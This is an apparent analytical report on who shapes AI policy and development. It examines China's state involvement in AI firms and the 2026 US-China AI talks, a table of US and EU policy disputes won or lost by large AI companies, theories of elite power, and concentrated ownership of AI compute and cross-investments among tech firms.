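WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings from before that later round, put Liang's stake at 81.6% and the state's at 0.28%. The state's stake was reportedly the only outside one with voting rights. The state can't outvote Liang with a stake that small, but Chinese officials don't need shares to pressure a company. They can delay its products, investigate its founder or refuse to let its staff travel.

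WireScreen found that none of China's five leading AI start-ups began as a state-owned company. It traced 18.1% of the Chinese operating company of Moonshot AI, one of the five, to eighteen government bodies that had invested through funds or partnerships. They included the national pension fund, Shenzhen's finance bureau and the city government of Yangzhou. This is a lot of state money, but it belongs to eighteen bodies with different budgets and bosses, and a city government may have invested mainly for a return.

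DeepSeek's history is therefore strong evidence that Beijing did not plan the company's AI breakthrough. It is also evidence that the state can quickly involve itself in a successful company, whether or not the founder wanted its help.

### What China's leaders know about advanced AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can see more of the industry than American regulators can, because companies must register the models they offer to the Chinese public and have them tested. For most of the past five years, however, the CAC tested mainly for political content, and those results are little help in judging whether a model can hack a power station.

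That has begun to change. In 2025 two organizations under the CAC published a second version of China's AI safety framework, which Sheehan says gives significant attention to extreme risks, including loss of human control. A third version followed in September 2026. A new working group on AI safety is turning the second version's list of risks into technical standards. Some people in the system evidently understand the main arguments about advanced AI.

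It is harder to judge how much of this reaches Xi. Sheehan observes that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to do so. The leadership has also had to catch up at least once, after ChatGPT's release. If a company keeps its most capable models for its own use, the CAC could know little about them, because the 2023 exemption covers models not offered to the public.

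Outsiders don't know what experts tell the Politburo, whether its members disagree about superintelligence, or whether the army is training its own frontier models. They also can't rule out a secret program. The evidence suggests that China has a coordinating center for AI with much more authority than any group in Washington, and that the officials around it know a good deal about advanced AI. Within China, the top leadership comes close to being a coordinated elite because its members know one another, have a published plan and can enforce much of it. The published plan doesn't cover what happens if AI far exceeds human abilities.

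### Xi, Trump and the 2026 talks

Chinese leaders spoke about AI risk several times in 2026, usually to Americans. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed at their May summit in Beijing to start talks on AI safety. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

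Xi visited Washington later that month. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

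Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later it was still not public who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the officials' November session took place.

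The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

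Bessent described a more definite result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major operations. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions human control but no military agreement.

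Xi gives up little by making these statements. China is behind the United States in advanced chips, so it has an obvious interest in asking the United States to be careful. He may still be sincere, since the party has spent decades making sure nothing in China escapes its control and has its own reasons to fear a machine that could escape it.

Neither motive gives Beijing power over American companies. It can restrict exports of rare earths and bargain, but it could not prevent Washington from tightening limits on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing also has less control over Chinese AI outside China. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so an order to withdraw one would not remove the copies already on foreign computers.

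Sheehan expects that, for now, the most important safety measures will be ones each country takes at home, with only light coordination between countries. Xi could order every Chinese company to stop training larger models, but OpenAI and Anthropic could continue unless Trump had agreed to stop them too.

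## Who won and who lost in disputes over AI policy

In the United States and Europe, unlike in China, companies, legislators and voters often argue about AI in public, so anyone can see who lost. Researchers can therefore apply Dahl's ruling-elite test by counting how often a suspected elite wins.

If an elite steers AI policy, its most likely members are the large companies that build advanced models or sell the chips and cloud services those models run on. Eight of them make a reasonable group to test: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI.

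### Eight disputes since 2024

| Dispute | What most companies that took a side wanted | Did the companies agree? | Who opposed them | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a California safety bill (2024) | No law | No. Anthropic gave the amended bill cautious support, and Musk backed it | AI scientists, safety groups, the actors' union | Companies won: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
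| SB 53, a milder California bill (2025) | No law, or an exemption for firms that follow federal or EU rules | No. Anthropic endorsed it | Safety groups, state legislators | Companies lost: Newsom signed it, and it is in force |
| Ten-year federal bar on state AI laws (2025) | The bar | No. Anthropic opposed it | Governors, state attorneys general, child-safety groups, populist Republicans | Companies lost: the Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
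| Later attempts to override state laws (2025–26) | One national standard | On the aim, but not on how strict the standard should be | House Democrats, unions, privacy and consumer groups | Companies mostly lost: Trump signed an executive order, but Congress has passed nothing |
| Sales of H200 chips to China (2025) | Nvidia wanted to sell | No. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft backed limits | Security officials, members of both parties | Nvidia won approval but has since stopped shipping |
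| Ban on selling Blackwell chips to China (2026) | Nvidia wanted no ban | No. Anthropic favors tighter limits | Leading members of both parties | Nvidia is losing: the ban is in the House's final defense bill but is not yet law |
| Delay to parts of the EU's AI Act (2025–26) | A delay | Broadly | Consumer and digital-rights groups | Companies won: the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses |
| 41 local data center measures (2026) | Freedom to build | Broadly | Residents, environmental groups | Companies lost all but one |

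Most of the companies that took a side lost, or were losing, five of the eight disputes, which is a poor record for a ruling elite. They got what they wanted in two, over SB 1047 and the European delay. In the remaining dispute, Nvidia won while several of the other companies backed its opponents.

The eight companies also rarely took the same side. They broadly agreed only in the disputes over the European delay, which they won, and the data centers, which they lost.

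These eight disputes are not a perfectly fair sample. All of them made the news, so the sample favors disputes in which the companies had strong opponents. It also omits disputes over copyright and military purchases. The two attempts to override state laws are parts of one dispute, and the two chip disputes are parts of another, so there are closer to six separate cases.

The companies did best where they had to persuade only one person. Newsom alone could veto SB 1047, and Trump alone could approve the H200 sales. The companies did worse when they had to persuade 100 senators or the voters of dozens of towns. But this is at most a tendency, since Newsom also signed SB 53, and the European delay needed the agreement of a parliament and 27 governments.

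SB 1047 would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Newsom vetoed the bill, complaining that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the state senator who wrote SB 1047, which relies more on making companies disclose what they do.

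In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two more AI safety bills. LaCasse reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The companies that defeated SB 1047 have therefore lost ground in California, although neither new law includes a "kill switch" like the one in the vetoed bill.

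Businesses other than frontier AI companies gained most from the delay to parts of the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend parts of the Act for two years. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and the European Parliament and member states agreed to one in May 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which would have applied from August 2026, now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products start in August 2028. The delay does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which are the rules that matter most to frontier AI companies.

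The data center votes were the most lopsided. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict construction, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of them, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others approved outright bans.

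Voters were responding to local concerns; residents told reporters they worried about water, electricity, noise and land. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) stresses anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had fought such projects for years. A company that loses in Piqua, Ohio, can still build somewhere else, so the votes may raise the cost of AI development more than they slow it.

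### The failed bar on state AI laws

The industry's most important defeat was over a ten-year moratorium, or temporary ban, on enforcing most state laws about AI. The industry had an early success on 22 May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a huge tax and spending bill that contained the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

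Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the Financial Times reported in June 2025. They argued that companies could not reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. OpenAI had also asked the White House for relief from state laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagreed, calling the moratorium far too blunt in the *New York Times* because AI was changing so fast and no federal rules existed to replace the state ones.

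A special Senate procedure lets budget bills pass with a simple majority but restricts them to matters of money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funds. A state could still regulate AI but would risk losing those funds.

The moratorium's opponents had little in common. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wanted to keep the power to enforce their own laws, and 17 Republican governors objected on similar grounds. Child-safety groups feared losing laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked the moratorium as a gift to the big technology companies. Another opponent, Senator Marsha Blackburn, represents Tennessee, whose legislature had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from copying musicians' voices.

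Blackburn nearly saved the measure by agreeing with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said companies would use that phrase to challenge those laws in court. Within about a day, Blackburn withdrew her support and proposed removing the whole provision. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

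The vote count makes the fight look more one-sided than it was. After Blackburn changed her mind, the provision's supporters could see they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove his own measure. Two days earlier, the industry might have won. Still, it lost a major decision in a chamber controlled by the president's party, to a coalition that no single person had organized.

Supporters of the idea kept trying. In November 2025 Trump and House Republican leaders wanted to put it into the annual defense bill, but they could not get enough support. Trump then signed an executive order in December that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states' laws stood unless a court struck them down. By October 2026 one such fight, over Colorado's law, was in court, according to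 Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

The most serious attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws came in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page plan within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

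Each successive proposal offered the companies less. The House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules in return. Cruz and Blackburn's version offered five years with exemptions, and the 2026 draft offered three years with audits. The companies' wishes also changed. LaCasse reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was promising to support state bills that strengthened AI safety.

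The dispute over state AI laws will continue in the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move against these laws since December 2025. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of party control, though they think a federal standard is possible.

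### Nvidia's chips and China

Nvidia did much better on its own than the industry did acting together. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on the grounds that the chips could strengthen China's military. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that shutting out American suppliers could help the Chinese chip maker Huawei grow and spread Chinese technology abroad (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*).

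In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling any to China. Anthropic supported it, as did Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have had priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with the White House's backing, and Congress left it out of the defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

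Republican leaders had tried to add the override of state AI laws to that same defense bill. Within a few weeks, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic lost to Nvidia on chips, but Anthropic got its way on state laws, and much of the industry failed to get the override it wanted. It is hard to find a shared plan behind those results.

Nvidia got a larger win the same month, when Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind its main Blackwell line, after intense lobbying by Huang. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of its H200 sales in China. Amodei said in January 2026 that such sales were a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

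Security officials lost too. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales quickly, according to three anonymous sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he sometimes did so over the objections of other departments. Government records are consistent with their account. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the bureau approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips intended for China between December 2025 and May 2026.

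It is less certain how much of this was due to Huang's lobbying. Sacks, who was still in the White House, was already arguing that selling some chips to China would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and the deal brought the government money. Trump may have been easy to persuade, and if so, his approval is weak evidence of Huang's influence.

Nvidia also needed permission from Beijing, where it had less success. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

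By November, chips were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back approvals. Nvidia then stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If those were all H200s, the US government's share would be about $600 million.

Nvidia was also losing influence in Congress. In July, legislators added three export-control measures to the next defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to have the chip rules removed or weakened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Lobbying the administration had worked a year earlier.

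Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he had had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for Beijing. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, and US prosecutors were examining whether Megaspeed had helped smuggle them to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. Huang said he did not believe he had shared confidential information or that she was an agent. He was back in his job by the end of the month.

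At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That week Scott also cleared the way for all three measures to go into the defense bill. On 9 December The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

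Even if the ban becomes law, Nvidia will keep part of what it won. The government could continue approving H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation for the change. Culpepper found that business usually gets its way on questions that voters ignore, because officials then rely on companies' expertise and face no political consequences for agreeing with them. Few voters had an opinion about H200 licenses in 2025, but by December 2026 the subject involved an alleged spy and a televised hearing. The three measures had entered the bill four months before Huang resigned, however, so publicity probably sped up Nvidia's defeat more than it caused it.

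### Questions that never come to a vote

Every dispute in the table reached a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a study of such decisions misses half of what powerful people do. They said a person also has power if he can confine public debate to questions that do not threaten him. This form of power, called agenda control, can work through a procedural rule, a friendly committee chairman, or a widespread belief that certain subjects are out of bounds.

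Matthew Crenson gave the classic example in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago and Gary, neighboring steel towns in Indiana, had similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against it in 1949, but Gary did nothing until 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary. Crenson concluded that the company had hardly needed to fight, because people expected it to object and so did not raise the issue.

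Dahl's allies replied that researchers could invent any number of questions that never came up and blame a hidden elite for each. Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago is a good answer, since it shows what Gary might otherwise have done. A similar study of AI would compare two places that have the same worries about it but depend on AI companies to different degrees.

California was among the first states to debate and pass laws on frontier models, even though most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. Its dependence on the industry did not keep regulation off the agenda, so the obvious candidate for an AI equivalent of Gary, Indiana, does not fit the comparison.

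The companies may have limited what legislators proposed, though. After Newsom's veto, SB 53 and the 2026 laws left out a shutdown requirement. Their drafters may have decided that the requirement was a bad idea, or they may have left it out because they expected another veto. The second explanation would be agenda control, and only the drafters' notes or testimony could show which is right.

The moratorium was an unusually open attempt at the same thing. It would have discouraged fifty state legislatures from deciding on AI rules for ten years, while taking no position on what those rules should say. Its supporters also put it into a bill so large that at least one House member voted for the bill without noticing the moratorium. It passed the House but failed in the Senate, after governors and attorneys general had had time to learn about it.

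Secrecy can have a similar effect, because nobody can oppose a decision they have not heard of. Nvidia accepted "non-public" conditions from Chinese regulators to get an important deal approved. Americans learned of this in December 2026, when Congress released testimony by the company's top lawyer, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to 'non-public' conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026). Any list of disputes compiled before then would have left it out.

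Voters have decided a lot about where data centers can go and nothing about how capable AI models should become, and the rules about who can raise a question may help explain why. In many American towns, residents can put a measure on the ballot themselves, but they can't do this for federal law. Committee chairs and party leaders in Congress can leave a bill waiting indefinitely, as they have with Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

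### Favors the companies need not request

Structural power, which Charles Lindblom described in *Politics and Markets* (1977), requires even less effort. He argued that business has a privileged position in any market economy. Companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ, while voters blame politicians when the economy does badly. Politicians therefore have a reason to keep companies content, even without lobbying. If a new rule frightens investors, they sell, companies cut jobs, and the politicians suffer for it. Lindblom stressed that this punishment is automatic and needs no one to organize it.

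On the day in November 2026 that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, the company's shares fell more than 12% in early trading, which put it on course to lose about $500 billion in value and dragged down the wider market, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Within days, President Trump told Vice President JD Vance to work with Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, despite the concerns of Trump's own national security agencies, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026).

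Trump also dialed into an Nvidia board meeting. The directors had ruled out Huang's return less than a week earlier, but they voted unanimously to reinstate him, and the shares rose by more than 34% the next morning (Tangermann, 2026, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*). Nvidia said its board had relied on input from senior officials in concluding that Huang posed no security risk (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

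Officials told CBS News for *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) that economic concerns motivated the president's effort. Trump called Huang's return the "best thing for the company and for the USA" (Reynolds, 2026, *Trump calls on Nvidia board to rehire Jensen Huang after scandal*). This is close to what Lindblom would predict, since the government worried more about Nvidia's value than about a security investigation. But Trump was also Huang's friend and admirer, and Huang may have asked for help. The board also reversed itself after a call from the White House, which shows a president's power over a company rather than a company's control of the government.

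Newsom's veto is another possible case. He began his veto message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might worry about losing those companies without hearing from any of them. But several had lobbied him hard, so the veto could reflect either structural power or ordinary lobbying.

A clearer test would be a case in which the government did a company a favor it did not want. One possible example is that Trump continued to oppose strong regulation after OpenAI had asked for mandatory safety rules. Lindblom might say that Trump was protecting an industry he depended on, even from a rule that one of its leading companies had requested. It is at least as likely that Trump dislikes regulation, or that OpenAI's rivals wanted something else.

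Structural power has limits. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith report that investors sold $2.5 trillion of technology shares in the days after the midterms. Members of Congress then moved toward a ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China, although they should have become more careful with the company if fear of the markets governed them. Lindblom would expect the new Congress to soften its plans for AI companies if the market losses start to cause job losses, a prediction that can be checked in 2027.

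### Whether the rich usually win

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence across American policy as a whole. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy. They estimated how many people at the middle of the income scale favored each change and how many at the 90th percentile did, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against it. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

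The US government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that one in five affluent Americans supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. When Gilens and Page compared three groups at once, the estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people on middle incomes. The last figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their result.

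The political scientists Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of rich and middle-income Americans agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, or roughly 98 questions to 87. Tossing a coin for each of the 185 would produce a split at least that uneven more than four times in ten.

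Gilens and Page answered that counting majorities throws information away, because it treats a policy that 51% of a group supports like one that 90% support. Their objection is fair, but when two groups' opinions are so similar, small errors in the polls can make it look as if one group matters and the other does not. The full model also explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did. The evidence suggests that affluent people and organized interests have more influence than others, but how much more is uncertain.

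None of the polling is recent enough to cover today's AI, and it cannot show a joint plan among high earners. In 2012, a household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 a year. Millions of people earn that much, and most of them have never met. A senator might vote as they would like because she has a similar income, went to the same kind of college and pays the same taxes. The statistics would look the same if they had conspired.

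Even if the critics were entirely right, that would not rule out a coordinated elite either. Rich and middle-income Americans could have had exactly equal influence over 1,779 questions about taxes, welfare and war while a dozen people who controlled the supply of AI chips agreed among themselves what to do with the chips, and a survey of income groups would not detect that agreement.

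## Ties of money, staff and ownership among AI's most powerful people

A small group that controlled the world's AI chips would have great power over AI. Five American companies own most of the chips, and some of the five also own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Former partners of investment firms hold senior posts in Washington. These ties are the best evidence for the claim that a coordinated elite controls AI development.

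### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the estimate relies on company disclosures and outside analysts and leaves out chips smuggled into China.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

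| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.0 million | Meta |
| xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These are middle estimates with wide margins. Google DeepMind could have been using anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI.

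Epoch AI also finds that the leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. Google and Meta, for example, use some of their chips to run their advertising systems, and Google rents others to outside customers. A cloud company therefore has spare capacity that it can give to one AI developer and refuse to another.

### Companies that invest in one another

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and had paid $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced new investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI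 going public or reaching a technological milestone.

Some of the same companies also own parts of Anthropic. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Nvidia, Microsoft and four other chip companies joined Google in buying $26 billion of shares at the offering price. A year earlier, Microsoft had committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia $10 billion (Fortune, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have therefore backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers.

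Much of the money invested in AI companies goes back to the investors. DW traces the pattern to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which then became a major customer of Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers it is renting. Quartz reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of the trend in late 2025, "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other."

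Even declared enemies do business this way. In May 2026 Anthropic said it had signed a deal to use chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centers, according to an announcement posted by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an Anthropic investor. SpaceX also owns xAI, so Musk's company is renting chips to a firm whose models compete with its own.

These investments do not give the big technology companies formal control of Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, so Amazon, for example, could not use its shares to remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a company set up by its seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board.

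M.G. Siegler, a technology investor and commentator, argues in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) that the big companies avoid controlling stakes only because such stakes would alarm regulators. He offers no evidence of their motives, and the founders of a successful start-up have their own reasons to keep their votes. But he is right that a company can have influence without a controlling stake. Anthropic made about 44% of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies can see its prices, and that they may put their own needs, or those of rivals they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened a federal inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

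Owning parts of two rivals can also change what an investor wants. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two AI companies, and one takes $1 billion of profit from the other. The fund gains $100 million on one holding and loses $100 million on the other, so it has little reason to finance that competition. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that US airline tickets cost 3 to 7% more because the same funds owned shares in competing airlines. Other economists have disputed the result. If it is right, rivals with the same shareholders can compete less without anyone arranging it.

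Executives have personal investments too. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of possible conflicts between Sam Altman's job and his many private holdings.

### The AI Now Institute's argument

The AI Now Institute has long argued that concentrated ownership determines what kind of AI the world gets. Myers West wrote in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024) that a handful of firms controlled the cloud infrastructure, data and labor needed to build AI at scale. She also argued that these firms had spent more than a decade influencing what AI researchers try to achieve, by shaping careers, prestige at conferences, and ideas about which work counted as advanced. Researchers then built ever larger systems, which only companies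 with enormous computing resources could run.

The ownership figures support the first part of her argument. It is harder to test whether companies changed what researchers wanted, since many researchers may have moved to larger systems because those systems worked better. Newcomers can still develop leading models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, but both depended on the cloud companies to do so. A large supply of chips does not guarantee a leading model either, since Epoch AI judges Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI laboratories to be well behind Google's and Meta's.

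Other specialists share her concern about power. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of European policymakers, academics and others about AI's risks to democracy. Concentration of power was the most common worry, at 55%, although only 22 people answered that round.

Myers West says a few companies gain power from the lack of a global plan, because where governments fail to coordinate, companies can set up their own forums and write their own standards. She does not claim that the companies share a plan themselves. The AI Now Institute concluded in 2025 that the public could not hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of these few companies.

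### People who change sides of the table

Staff move between AI companies, investors and government. Scott Kupor was the first employee of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and became its managing partner before he took over the federal personnel office. Sriram Krishnan also came from the firm and worked on AI policy in the White House. David Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and kept working there while he advised Trump. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, had been an executive at the AI data company Scale AI and, before that, chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm.

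Officials from earlier governments have moved the other way, into AI companies. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, both joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first global AI safety summit as Britain's prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

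Moves between AI companies and government can affect policy in at least two ways. A former colleague is more likely to return a call, and an official who hopes to work for a company one day may be reluctant to anger it. Each side also has an innocent reason to hire from the other, since few people understand both AI and government.

Having worked together does not make people allies either. Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, now its main competitor. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it.

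Access to politicians can also bring less influence than it seems to. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) draws on questionnaires sent to 12 people with senior roles in government, business, universities and civil society. One senator said he could not do his job without help from interest groups, but that he asks each group who disagrees with it and why. If he later finds that a group hid an important objection, he discounts its views. One senator's description of his own habits is thin evidence, but it suggests that lobbyists who get a meeting still have to compete to be believed.

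### What the "AI executive elite" believes

People with the same beliefs might act alike without any need to meet. Pérez-Urbina tested how far AI's leaders do share beliefs. He began by listing an "AI executive elite" of 19 people, using four rules:

1. The chief executives and chief technology officers of the five companies with the largest shares of the market for generative AI models: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.
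2. The managing partners of the ten largest venture capital firms, if their firm had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic.
3. The chief executive and chief technology officer of Nvidia.
4. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, because of their public profiles and their involvement in AI.

This is a clear definition, which many theories of elite rule lack. But the list has no government officials and nobody from a Chinese company, so it could not by itself be the group that steers both companies and governments.

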